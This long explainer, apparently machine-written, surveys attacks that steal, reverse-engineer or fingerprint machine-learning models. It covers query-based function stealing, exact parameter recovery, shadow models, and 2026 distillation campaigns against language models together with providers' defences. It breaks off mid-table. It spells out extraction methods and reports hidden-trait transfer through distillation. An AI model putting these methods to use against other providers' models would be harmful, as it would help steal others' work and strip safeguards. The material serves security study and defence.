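# Stealing or reverse engineering a model compared with identifying its pretrained components

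## What an attacker can want from a model it can only query

Attacks on the confidentiality of a machine-learning model try to uncover something its owner keeps secret: what the model would answer to any input, the numbers inside it, the choices made in building it, or the public model it started from. Owners often keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it through an online interface. Customers, who may include attackers, then have black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and read outputs. The model under attack is called the victim model. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) surveys more than a hundred papers on such attacks and the defences against them. It traces the earliest work to 2005 and most of the rest to 2016 and later.

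### A victim built on someone else's model

Suppose a company wants to sell a service that tells photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. Training a neural network from scratch would take more pictures and computing than the company has, so it downloads ResNet18, a public image model that its makers trained on more than a million labelled photographs. This earlier training is called pretraining. ResNet18 is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below. Its architecture is the number, kind and order of these layers. Its parameters, or weights, are the roughly 11.7 million numbers that training adjusts.

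The last layer of ResNet18 sorts pictures into a thousand categories that the company doesn't need, so the company removes that layer. The remaining layers turn any picture into a list of 512 numbers, called features. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to more abstract patterns. The company adds a small classifier that takes the features as input, and trains it on a private collection of perhaps 20,000 dog and cat pictures. The pretrained layers are called a frozen feature extractor if the company leaves them unchanged, while adjusting some of them during training is called fine-tuning. With a frozen extractor and a single new layer, the company trains 1,026 numbers (512 weights and one offset for each animal) and reuses about 11.2 million.

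This practice is called transfer learning. The pretrained model is the teacher, the new model built on it is the student, and the borrowed part of the student is its pretrained component. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) studies attacks on student models and distinguishes three kinds of output that a service might return. It might return probabilities, such as 0.93 for dog and 0.07 for cat, probabilities with some noise added but not enough to change which label ranks first, or only the label "dog". The label alone gives the attacker the least information, because a dog-or-cat label carries at most one bit and doesn't show how confident the model was.

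### Four goals and how to score them

An attacker who wants to use the service without paying for it, or to sell a rival one, needs a working copy of the model. In function stealing, the attacker sends the model many pictures, records its answers and trains a new model, called the surrogate, to reproduce them. The surrogate's internal structure need not resemble the victim's. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that a linear model or an ensemble of decision trees will do if it matches the victim's answers closely enough. The paper distinguishes function stealing from stealing the stored model file, which requires no queries or training.

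Two scores are standard for a surrogate, and Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, give formulas for both. Write $f$ for the victim, $\hat f$ for the surrogate, and $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for test inputs with true labels $y_1,\dots,y_N$. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i)=y_i\big),\qquad \text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\big),$$

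where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the equation in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Accuracy compares the surrogate with the truth, fidelity with the victim. The two can come apart. Say the victim and the surrogate each get 900 of 1,000 test pictures right. If they fail on the same 100 pictures, fidelity is 100%, because with only two animals there is only one wrong answer to give. If they fail on entirely different pictures, they disagree on 200 and fidelity drops to 80%, although accuracy is 90% in both cases.

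Which score matters depends on what the copy is for. A rival seller cares about accuracy. Someone who wants to rehearse a further attack offline needs a copy that also makes the victim's mistakes, so they will look at fidelity or at transferability, which is the share of inputs doctored to fool the copy that also fool the victim. In both cases, an attack is better if it needs fewer queries.

In parameter recovery, the attacker wants the victim's actual weights, and succeeds if the recovered values equal the true ones or come very close. The order of the neurons within a hidden layer is arbitrary, so swapping two of them, together with all their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs. An attacker can't distinguish the two versions by querying, so recovery can be exact only up to changes of this kind. Oliynyk and colleagues note that an attacker who recovers the parameters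 automatically gets identical behaviour. But a surrogate can agree with the victim on every test picture and still have quite different weights, or even a different architecture. Oliynyk and colleagues divide the number of queries by the number of parameters to compare attacks on models of different sizes.

A more modest aim, called attribute inference, is to learn facts about the victim, such as how many layers it has or which optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) its builders chose. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) predicted 12 attributes of small networks that read handwritten digits. It used a metamodel, a classifier that takes a victim's outputs as input and predicts the victim's attributes.

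Such an attack is best judged by comparing its accuracy on each attribute with chance, because some attributes are easier to guess than others. In the main experiment by Oh and colleagues, with 100 queries and probability outputs, one metamodel correctly predicted the batch size (how many training examples the victim's builders processed at a time) in 50.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for guessing among three options. It scored 54.0% on whether the victim was an ensemble of several networks, where guessing would give 50%. Only the batch-size result tells an attacker much, although the two scores are similar. Even knowing every attribute would not give the attacker a model that can classify images. Oh and colleagues call their method complementary to copying, since training a copy usually requires assuming an architecture first.

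Component identification gives the attacker the least information, a single name. The attacker lists known models that the company might have started from and tries to decide which of them the victim contains. For the dog-and-cat service, the right answer is "ResNet18". "None" must also be a possible answer, because the company may have used a model that isn't on the list or trained its own from scratch. With seven candidates, there are therefore eight possible answers, which can be encoded in three bits. But for this victim, the right answer identifies about 11.2 million weights that anyone can download.

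Chen and colleagues score identification by inference accuracy, the share of victims for which the attack names the right candidate. The baseline is about 14%, the accuracy of guessing among seven candidates. Victims that contain no candidate need a separate score, because an attack that always named a candidate could have perfect inference accuracy and still be wrong about every one of these victims. Such errors matter a good deal if the purpose is to accuse someone. Chen and colleagues list forensic uses of this kind alongside hostile ones. A model's owner may want to trace services that use it in forbidden ways, and a security team may want to find services built on a teacher with a known flaw.

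### Surrogates and shadow models

Attackers train two kinds of extra model, and confusing them makes it hard to say what an attack requires. A surrogate is a copy of the victim that the attacker trains on the victim's answers and keeps. The attacker trains a shadow model for practice. They already know the fact about it that is hidden in the victim, so they can use it to learn how that fact shows up in a model's outputs.

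The technique comes from a different attack, which *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) used to infer whether a given record was in a victim model's training data. An attacker with only black-box access to the victim can train several "shadow" models in the same way as the victim, on similar data that does not overlap with the victim's. Because the attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, they can label its outputs "member" or "non-member". They use these labeled outputs to train an attack model, which they then apply to the victim. More shadow models make the attack more accurate, but *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) describes the large number usually required as a considerable computing burden, especially when the models are big.

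The 5,000 digit classifiers on which Oh and colleagues trained their metamodel, which they call meta-training models, serve the same purpose. They are examples whose attributes are already known, and none is a copy of the victim.

Papers use the terms "surrogate" and "shadow model" inconsistently. *GAMIN* (2019) treats them as synonyms, and *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) uses "shadow model" for the copy, which is trained on up to a million answers from the victim. The confusion is partly understandable, because one model can be both. *ML-Leaks* (2018) describes an attacker who trains a single shadow model to mimic the victim, and suggests model extraction as one way to get it. The two can usually be told apart by what the attacker does with the model. A surrogate is a copy that is either the attacker's goal or a stand-in for the victim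 in later attacks, while a shadow model supplies labelled examples of how models with a known property behave.

### Where the contrast with identification comes from

The claim that identification is a separate and less demanding task comes from a paper that Chen and colleagues published at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. In the introduction, they wrote that their study "should not be confused" with research on model stealing or model reverse engineering, which they described as trying to steal the exact victim model, build a surrogate with similar functionality, or infer other internal information. Their study exploits the practice of sharing models and aims only to detect quickly whether pretrained components are present.

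Their technical reason was that earlier attacks needed "massive attack queries or shadow models", which they considered a key weakness. Their own attack sends the victim pairs of images that look different but that one candidate feature extractor turns into nearly the same features, then checks whether the victim's answers match. It only has to identify an existing feature extractor, which they said takes few queries, and doesn't try to recover parameters or architecture. They added that earlier methods also relied on stronger assumptions, such as a known architecture or access to probabilities, while theirs needs only labels and no knowledge of the victim's training data.

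So the statement bundles several claims together: a different goal, fewer queries, no shadow models and weaker assumptions. They can stand or fall separately.

### Loose words

Even that one paper uses "reverse engineering" in two senses. Its review of related work lists an earlier method for fingerprinting teacher models under "model reverse engineering", and the paper then says the new attack can "quickly and efficiently reverse engineer most parts" of the victim, meaning the transferred ones. These uses conflict less than they seem to, because an attacker who knows the teacher can get its weights from the public file. But the term alone doesn't show whether an attack recovers a model or identifies its pretrained components.

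Surveys do not help much, because each defines the terms differently. Oliynyk and colleagues treat "reverse-engineering attack", "model stealing" and "model extraction" as synonyms that cover weights, training settings, architecture and behaviour. Oh and colleagues had used "reverse-engineering" more narrowly, for inferring attributes, and "model extraction" for obtaining copies and exact parameters. *DREAM* (2023) keeps the narrower sense, using "model attribute reverse engineering" to mean predicting the architecture and training choices.

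*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a model extraction attack in its glossary as one that aims to replicate a victim's functionality, but the attacker's goals it describes also include recovering exact parameters, architecture and even training data. It classes metamodels as extraction, along with a fingerprinting attack on language models that run on local devices. A companion survey, *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), also applies the term to the theft of prompts, and reserves "reverse-engineer" for attempts to recover weights and structure. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) uses "extraction" more narrowly to mean cloning a model through queries, and divides it into stealing functionality and stealing architecture.

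These schemes often have no separate category for identifying pretrained components. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sorts attacks on AI systems into eleven types. Model extraction is one of them, but detecting a pretrained component does not appear in any of the headings.

"Teacher" and "student" also have two meanings. In transfer learning, the student contains layers of the teacher, but in distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, the student may share no layers with its teacher. Some authors call a stolen copy a "student model" in this second sense. From here on, both words have their transfer-learning sense, and the other terms are used as follows.

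| Term | What other authors may call it |
|---|---|
| Victim model | Target model, oracle, secret model, mentor model |
| Function stealing | Model extraction, model stealing, copy attack, functionality extraction |
| Surrogate model | Substitute, knockoff, copycat, clone, student model, sometimes shadow model |
| Fidelity | Agreement, similarity, extraction accuracy |
| Parameter recovery | Parameter stealing, model extraction |
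| Attribute inference | Model reverse engineering, architecture stealing, metamodel attack |
| Component identification | Teacher model fingerprinting, occasionally model reverse engineering |

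## Copying what a model does

Training a classifier ordinarily requires collecting examples and paying people to label them. Function stealing gets the labels from the victim model instead, so each query provides one training example. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) reasons that since the owner got the model by running a learning algorithm, an attacker should be able to get a reasonable copy by running one too.

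### The procedure

The attacker starts by choosing inputs. For the dog-and-cat service, the ideal inputs would be photographs like the 20,000 that the company trained on, but an outsider may not have any. Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks on image classifiers by the pictures available to the attacker. Some attackers have pictures from the same source as the victim's training data. Others have pictures of dogs and cats from another source, or only unrelated pictures such as landscapes and furniture. In "data-free" attacks, the attacker generates pictures instead of using real ones.

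The attacker then sends the inputs to the victim and records what comes back, which gives a list of pairs $(x_1,f(x_1)),\dots,(x_n,f(x_n))$. What follows is ordinary supervised training. The attacker picks an architecture for the surrogate $\hat f_\theta$ and adjusts its weights $\theta$ to make the loss

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c} f_c(x_i)\,\log \hat f_{\theta,c}(x_i)$$

as small as possible. Here $f_c(x_i)$ is the probability that the victim gives to category $c$, and $\hat f_{\theta,c}(x_i)$ is the surrogate's probability for the same category. If the victim returns only labels, the attacker sets $f_c(x_i)$ to 1 for the named category and 0 for the rest.

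Last, the attacker tests the surrogate on inputs that played no part in its training.

Queries can cost money, and many of them may alert the owner, so attackers borrow methods that machine-learning researchers developed for training with fewer labels. In active learning, the attacker queries only inputs on which the current surrogate is very uncertain. In semi-supervised learning, the surrogate also learns from pictures that the attacker never sent to the victim. Jagielski and Papernot found that with semi-supervised learning an attacker can get a very accurate copy by querying only a small fraction of a large unlabelled collection.

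The attacker never trains a shadow model in this procedure. Chen and colleagues criticized earlier attacks for needing massive numbers of queries or shadow models, but only the criticism about queries could apply to function stealing.

### Accuracy and fidelity on ten photographs

Suppose the attacker tests two surrogates on ten new photographs, five of dogs (D) and five of cats (C). The victim gets photographs 5 and 10 wrong.

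| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | D | D | D | D | D | C | C | C | C | C | | |
| Victim | D | D | D | D | C | C | C | C | C | D | 80% | |
| Copy A | D | D | D | D | C | D | C | C | C | D | 70% | 90% |
| Copy B | C | D | D | D | D | C | C | C | C | C | 90% | 70% |

Copy A makes both of the victim's mistakes and one of its own, so it gives the correct answer on seven photographs and the victim's answer on nine. Copy B makes a single mistake, on a photograph that the victim got right, so it gives the correct answer on nine and the victim's answer on seven. A rival seller would therefore choose copy B, and someone preparing a further attack would choose copy A.

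The two scores do constrain each other. If the victim's accuracy is $a$ and the copy's accuracy on the same inputs is $b$, then

$$a+b-1\;\le\;\text{fidelity}\;\le\;1-|a-b|.$$

The lower limit holds because the two models agree wherever both are right, which happens on at least a share $a+b-1$ of the inputs. The upper limit holds because they disagree wherever exactly one of them is right, which happens on at least a share $|a-b|$. Copy B's fidelity of 70% equals its lower limit, and copy A's fidelity of 90% equals its upper limit. The upper limit also means that a copy more accurate than its victim can't have perfect fidelity.

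### Three early attacks on image classifiers

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that the company MetaMind hosted online. They used only its labels. Starting from a small set of digits, they trained a rough surrogate and used it to make new inputs. For each image $x$ they computed how the surrogate's score for the victim's label changed with each pixel, and moved every pixel a small step $\lambda$ in the corresponding direction:

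$$x'=x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial \hat f_{f(x)}(x)}{\partial x}\right).$$

They sent the new images to the victim, retrained the surrogate on its answers and repeated the cycle. The method concentrates queries on images where the surrogate's answer is most sensitive to small changes, because the victim's labels for those images help most to locate the border between two digits. After about 6,400 queries, the surrogate classified roughly 81% of test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the victim. That accuracy would be poor for a competing product, but the researchers wanted the surrogate for creating images that would fool the victim. Images altered to fool the surrogate also fooled the victim 84.24% of the time.

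*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) aimed to make a usable copy. The attacker has no pictures from the victim's training data and doesn't know what its output categories mean, so the researchers sent the victim random photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. With 60,000 queries, their copy of a classifier for 256 kinds of object reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with the victim's 78.8%. For a classifier of 200 bird species, the copy reached 68.0% and the victim 76.5%. The researchers also made what they considered a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30. These accuracies are a poor measure of fidelity, because by the limits above, the object classifier and its copy could agree on anything from 54.2% to 96.6% of the test pictures.

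*Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Maini and colleagues, 2021) copies an image classifier, the victim, without using any real images. A network called the generator turns random numbers into images. The attacker trains the generator to produce images on which the copy and the victim disagree, and trains the copy to match the victim on them. Improving the generator requires many queries, because the attacker can only estimate how a small change to an image would affect the victim's output by changing the image and querying the victim again. The copy reached 99% of the victim's accuracy on photographs of house numbers after 2 million queries, and 92% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, after 20 million. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so the attacker sent 400 queries for every labelled picture used to train the victim.

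The victim models differ too much to rank the three methods, but the range from 6,400 to 20 million queries shows how much the number needed depends on what the attacker already has and what the copy is for.

### Why a trained copy is not exact

More queries don't close the gap completely. To find out how closely a trained copy could match the victim in the best case, Jagielski, Papernot and their co-authors imagined an attacker who knows everything about how the owner built the victim, including the architecture, optimiser and exact training data. They ran the owner's training procedure twice and compared the two models. If training were fully deterministic, the models would be identical.

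An attacker far better informed than any real one would still not reproduce the victim's function exactly by training a copy. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Even if both are fixed, graphics processors can add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently. Small differences early in training grow into different decisions on some inputs.

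This limits fidelity much more than accuracy. Two models trained by the same procedure can be equally good at telling dogs from cats and still classify the difficult photographs differently. To get an exact copy, Jagielski and Papernot used a different kind of attack, which solves for the weights directly.

### What published scores leave out

By 2025 there were dozens of function-stealing methods, and it was hard to say which was best. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them on image classifiers. Only a small fraction of those 47 stated explicitly what the attacker was assumed to know and be able to do, and in some cases the experiments didn't follow the stated assumptions. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore worked out most of the assumptions from the experiments.

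They then grouped the attacks by factors including the attacker's data, the victim's outputs and whether the surrogate had the victim's architecture, because they considered comparisons fair only within a group. Few of the attacks were comparable. A quarter of the possible set-ups had appeared in only one or two papers, and several in none. Many papers also reported too few of the relevant scores. It is impossible to tell from the numbers alone whether a method that gets 90% accuracy from 50,000 queries with probabilities and similar pictures is better than one that gets 80% from labels and unrelated pictures.

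Oliynyk and colleagues also point to an advantage that earlier work had overlooked, which is that attackers often start the surrogate from a public pretrained model. The copies in *Knockoff Nets*, for example, started from weights trained on ImageNet. If the public model's training images resemble the victim's, the surrogate begins with much of what it needs, and researchers then credit the queries with performance that came from pretraining. A later section covers how much more an attacker gains by starting from the victim's own pretrained component.

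Attacks on text models, recommender systems and driving systems also exist, but Oliynyk and colleagues judged the research outside image classification too scattered to support general conclusions about how to evaluate it. Most large-scale copying reported since then has targeted language models, and the figures for it come from companies and governments rather than controlled experiments.

### Language models as victims

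A language model answers with text, which may run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), so one reply gives a copier far more to learn from than a label such as "dog". As before, the copier collects requests, records the replies and trains a surrogate to produce similar ones. The surrogate is usually already a capable language model, and the copier wants to add particular skills to it, such as programming. Fidelity matters little here, since two good replies to the same request can differ in every sentence.

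This is distillation without the owner's permission. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. A copier can also have the victim model supply scores instead of answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores they receive. Anthropic found DeepSeek using its Claude language models in this way.

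Copiers especially want the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Providers often hide this text or return only a summary. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of stealing reasoning traces around the release of DeepSeek's R1, and suggests that Google probably began hiding Gemini's traces for fear of distillation.

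### The campaigns reported in 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of running campaigns to extract Claude's capabilities. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, mostly about programming and the use of software tools, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. For comparison, a Google report cited by Lawfare described an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries.

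In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused actors, most of them based in China, of extracting capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate banking committee about a larger case. It attributed around 28.8 million exchanges and about 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026).

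Anthropic gave new counts in its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The counts cover periods from two weeks to three months, so the table also includes a daily average.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (more than) | Average per day (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
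| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges can't be added to the 28.8 million in the June letter, because the periods overlap. Even if all 28.8 million took place in May or early June, at least 122 million would have taken place in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Unless Anthropic later found older traffic that it had missed, the campaign grew after the letter. Anthropic says the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

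These totals can't be compared directly with the query counts of the image attacks, where every query produces one training example. Over ten days in June, Zhipu sent more than 3 million requests, and according to Anthropic it used most of them to clean up material it had already distilled. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training. In those cases the customers chose the inputs. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so it got training data without sending the queries itself.

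Like Anthropic, OpenAI has reported such a campaign. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt, which began by early July, to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. OpenAI says the operators got the reasoning by interacting with the models, without breaking its encryption or getting into its databases, so this was an attack through queries rather than a theft of files.

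In the same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broadest accusation so far in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

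### The replies, and what outsiders can check

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered the June letter for the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment, and the article instead quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, a company that Anthropic's report named three months later. Tian called distillation a widely adopted technique for compressing models and described the accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and slow China's progress. He addresses whether the practice is wrong and why Anthropic objects to it, but not whether the 28.8 million exchanges took place.

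Outsiders can't count the exchanges because the records are on Anthropic's servers. The attribution to particular companies also rests on private evidence. Anthropic cites network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies that saw the same actors. For Moonshot, it says that request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can partly follow one piece of the evidence on MiniMax, because Anthropic compared the timing of the campaign with MiniMax's public product roadmap. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If the logs are as Anthropic describes them, this shift is hard to explain as ordinary customer use.

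The dates printed in the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory can't all be right. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of that September. R1 came out in January 2025. Later versions of DeepSeek's models may account for some of the mismatch. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download.

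The advisory also seems to conflict with Anthropic's account. The agencies write that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to train Kimi K3. Anthropic writes that only one of the distillation cases in its report involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu. The agencies may have had other sources. All this is a reason to be careful about who copied which model and when, but it casts little doubt on the existence of large campaigns, which two companies and three agencies report.

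How much the copying helped is harder to determine. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should ask this before they restrict access to AI models. An exchange count measures how much a company collected, but not how much of that went into a finished model or how good the model would have been without it. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to the companies' work. But scale alone would also fit companies that collect cheap data in bulk and gain only modestly from it.

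### What a copy inherits

The best public evidence comes from experiments that start from a known model and compare results. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports one in which DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a public model from Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples produced with its own model, R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, it solved 47.0%. Copying a stronger model's worked answers was therefore much more effective than learning by trial and error, at least with the amount of computing DeepSeek used.

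Far fewer examples can be enough. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of the same Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. A thousand worked problems can't contain much mathematics that Qwen hadn't already seen in pretraining, so they more likely taught it to use what it knew in longer and more careful reasoning. If so, the benefit of distillation depends heavily on the model being trained, and a small campaign to copy a well-chosen skill could matter more than a large one.

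Anthropic has measured how much access to a model's full reasoning helps in copying it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a model distilled from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, when given the full reasoning and 71.8% when given summaries of it. Hiding the exact reasoning therefore lowered the copy's score by 8.6 points but still left it able to repair most of the programs. Without the undistilled model's score, the comparison doesn't show how much the copy learned in total. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a difference in the same direction for programming and defensive security work.

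A distilled model can also gain skills outside the subject of the copied exchanges. Anthropic says that in its own research, distilled models gained dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little about either. It attributes this to general reasoning ability, which helps with nearly every task.

In February, Anthropic wrote that distilled models were unlikely to keep the victim's safeguards, and by September it said without qualification that the safeguards don't transfer. This is partly because some safeguards are separate programs on the provider's servers that screen requests and replies, and training on the replies doesn't reproduce them. A copier could train a model to refuse harmful requests using examples of the victim's refusals, but a copier who collects programming exchanges will have few such examples and little reason to add more. Anthropic's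 September statement is therefore a fair description of what copiers do, but distillation doesn't have to lose every safeguard.

Distillation can even transfer traits that nobody can see in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that might refer to the trait, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the sequences. The new model named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models. So a copy that shares its victim's pretrained component may pick up hidden preferences along with a skill such as programming, while a copy built on an unrelated base can learn the skill without them.

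### The defences of October 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic described its response. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that early evidence suggests a reduction of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". That is the same range, and it refers only to reasoning, not to all the text that copiers receive. Copiers still receive ordinary answers and may still receive summaries, from which Anthropic's own test copy learned enough to score 71.8%. The figure also can't include extraction that Anthropic fails to notice.

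许 describes three layers of defence. The first restricts access to the reasoning. Under what Anthropic calls preserved thinking, customers can't alter the earlier part of a conversation on which Claude's reasoning depends. This measure applies to accounts for software access created on or after 31 August 2026 and, according to Anthropic's help pages, to all such accounts for the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The second layer is a two-stage classifier that detects attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%. The third makes repeated attempts harder through tighter usage limits and, since 24 September, more expensive through charges for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began.

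许 also lists the drawbacks that Anthropic admits. Some developers have to change their software to work with preserved thinking, and a few legitimate customers have requests blocked and pay for them anyway. Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and with it a meaningful amount of revenue. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory also recommends subtly altering replies to suspected distillers. An honest customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing it.

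OpenAI reported a similar improvement in November. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes defences that include model training, separate safeguards and investigations of coordinated campaigns. O'Shei reports that in an internal test of attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation, the success rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Unlike Anthropic's figure, this rate comes from test attacks and does not measure what real copiers took.

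O'Shei objects to hiding a model's reasoning from copiers because this also hides it from customers. He argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them when a model works on its own for a long time, since mistakes often show up there first. He has a point about the harm to customers, which summaries only partly reduce because they may omit the step that went wrong.

How much a provider benefits from safeguards also depends on what other providers do. Anthropic observed Zhipu give up on Fable after the model's stronger cyber safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

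## Recovering a model's exact parameters

In parameter recovery, the attacker treats the victim model as a formula with unknown numbers and calculates those numbers from its outputs on inputs chosen to reveal them, rather than training a copy. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compare this to breaking a cipher, where an attacker chooses messages, studies their encryptions and works out the secret key. Cryptographers spent decades learning to design ciphers that resist such attacks, but neural networks are designed for accuracy.

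### What counts as an exact copy

Two models are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Because computers round numbers, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov allow a small error $\varepsilon$ and a small share $\delta$ of exceptions. Models $f$ and $g$ are $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs $S$ if

$$\Pr_{x\in S}\big[\,|f(x)-g(x)|\le\varepsilon\,\big]\ge 1-\delta .$$

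This is much stricter than high fidelity, because both the scores and the labels have to match, and $S$ may include inputs that look like random noise.

Even a functionally equivalent copy can have different weights. For example, a neuron might multiply its input $x$ by 3 and pass on the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. If the next layer multiplies that by 4, the neuron contributes $4\max(3x,0)$. Doubling the 3 and halving the 4 gives $2\max(6x,0)$, which is the same for every $x$, so an attacker can't tell from queries which pair of weights the victim uses. The same is true of multiplying the first weight by any positive factor and dividing the second by it. A negative factor changes the output. A factor of −1, for instance, gives $-4\max(-3x,0)$, which is 0 at $x=1$, where the original neuron contributes 12. An attacker therefore has to find the sign of each neuron but can ignore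 its scale.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) lists two changes, besides rescaling and reordering neurons, that no query can detect: merging two neurons with identical weights, and deleting a neuron whose output the next layer multiplies by zero. There may be others. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted some networks whose outputs matched the victim's to within $2^{-45}$, but they couldn't match the weights to the victim's by reordering and rescaling.

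### Solving for the weights of a simple classifier

Logistic regression is a classifier with no hidden layers. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$ called the bias, and turns the sum into a probability:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}=w\cdot x+\beta .$$

The logarithm on the right is called the log-odds. It undoes the curve, so every answer gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used these equations to attack models on commercial services.

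Suppose the victim has two inputs, weights $(2,-1)$ and a bias of 0.5. The attacker, who knows none of these numbers, sends three queries.

| Query | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | $\beta=0.498$ |
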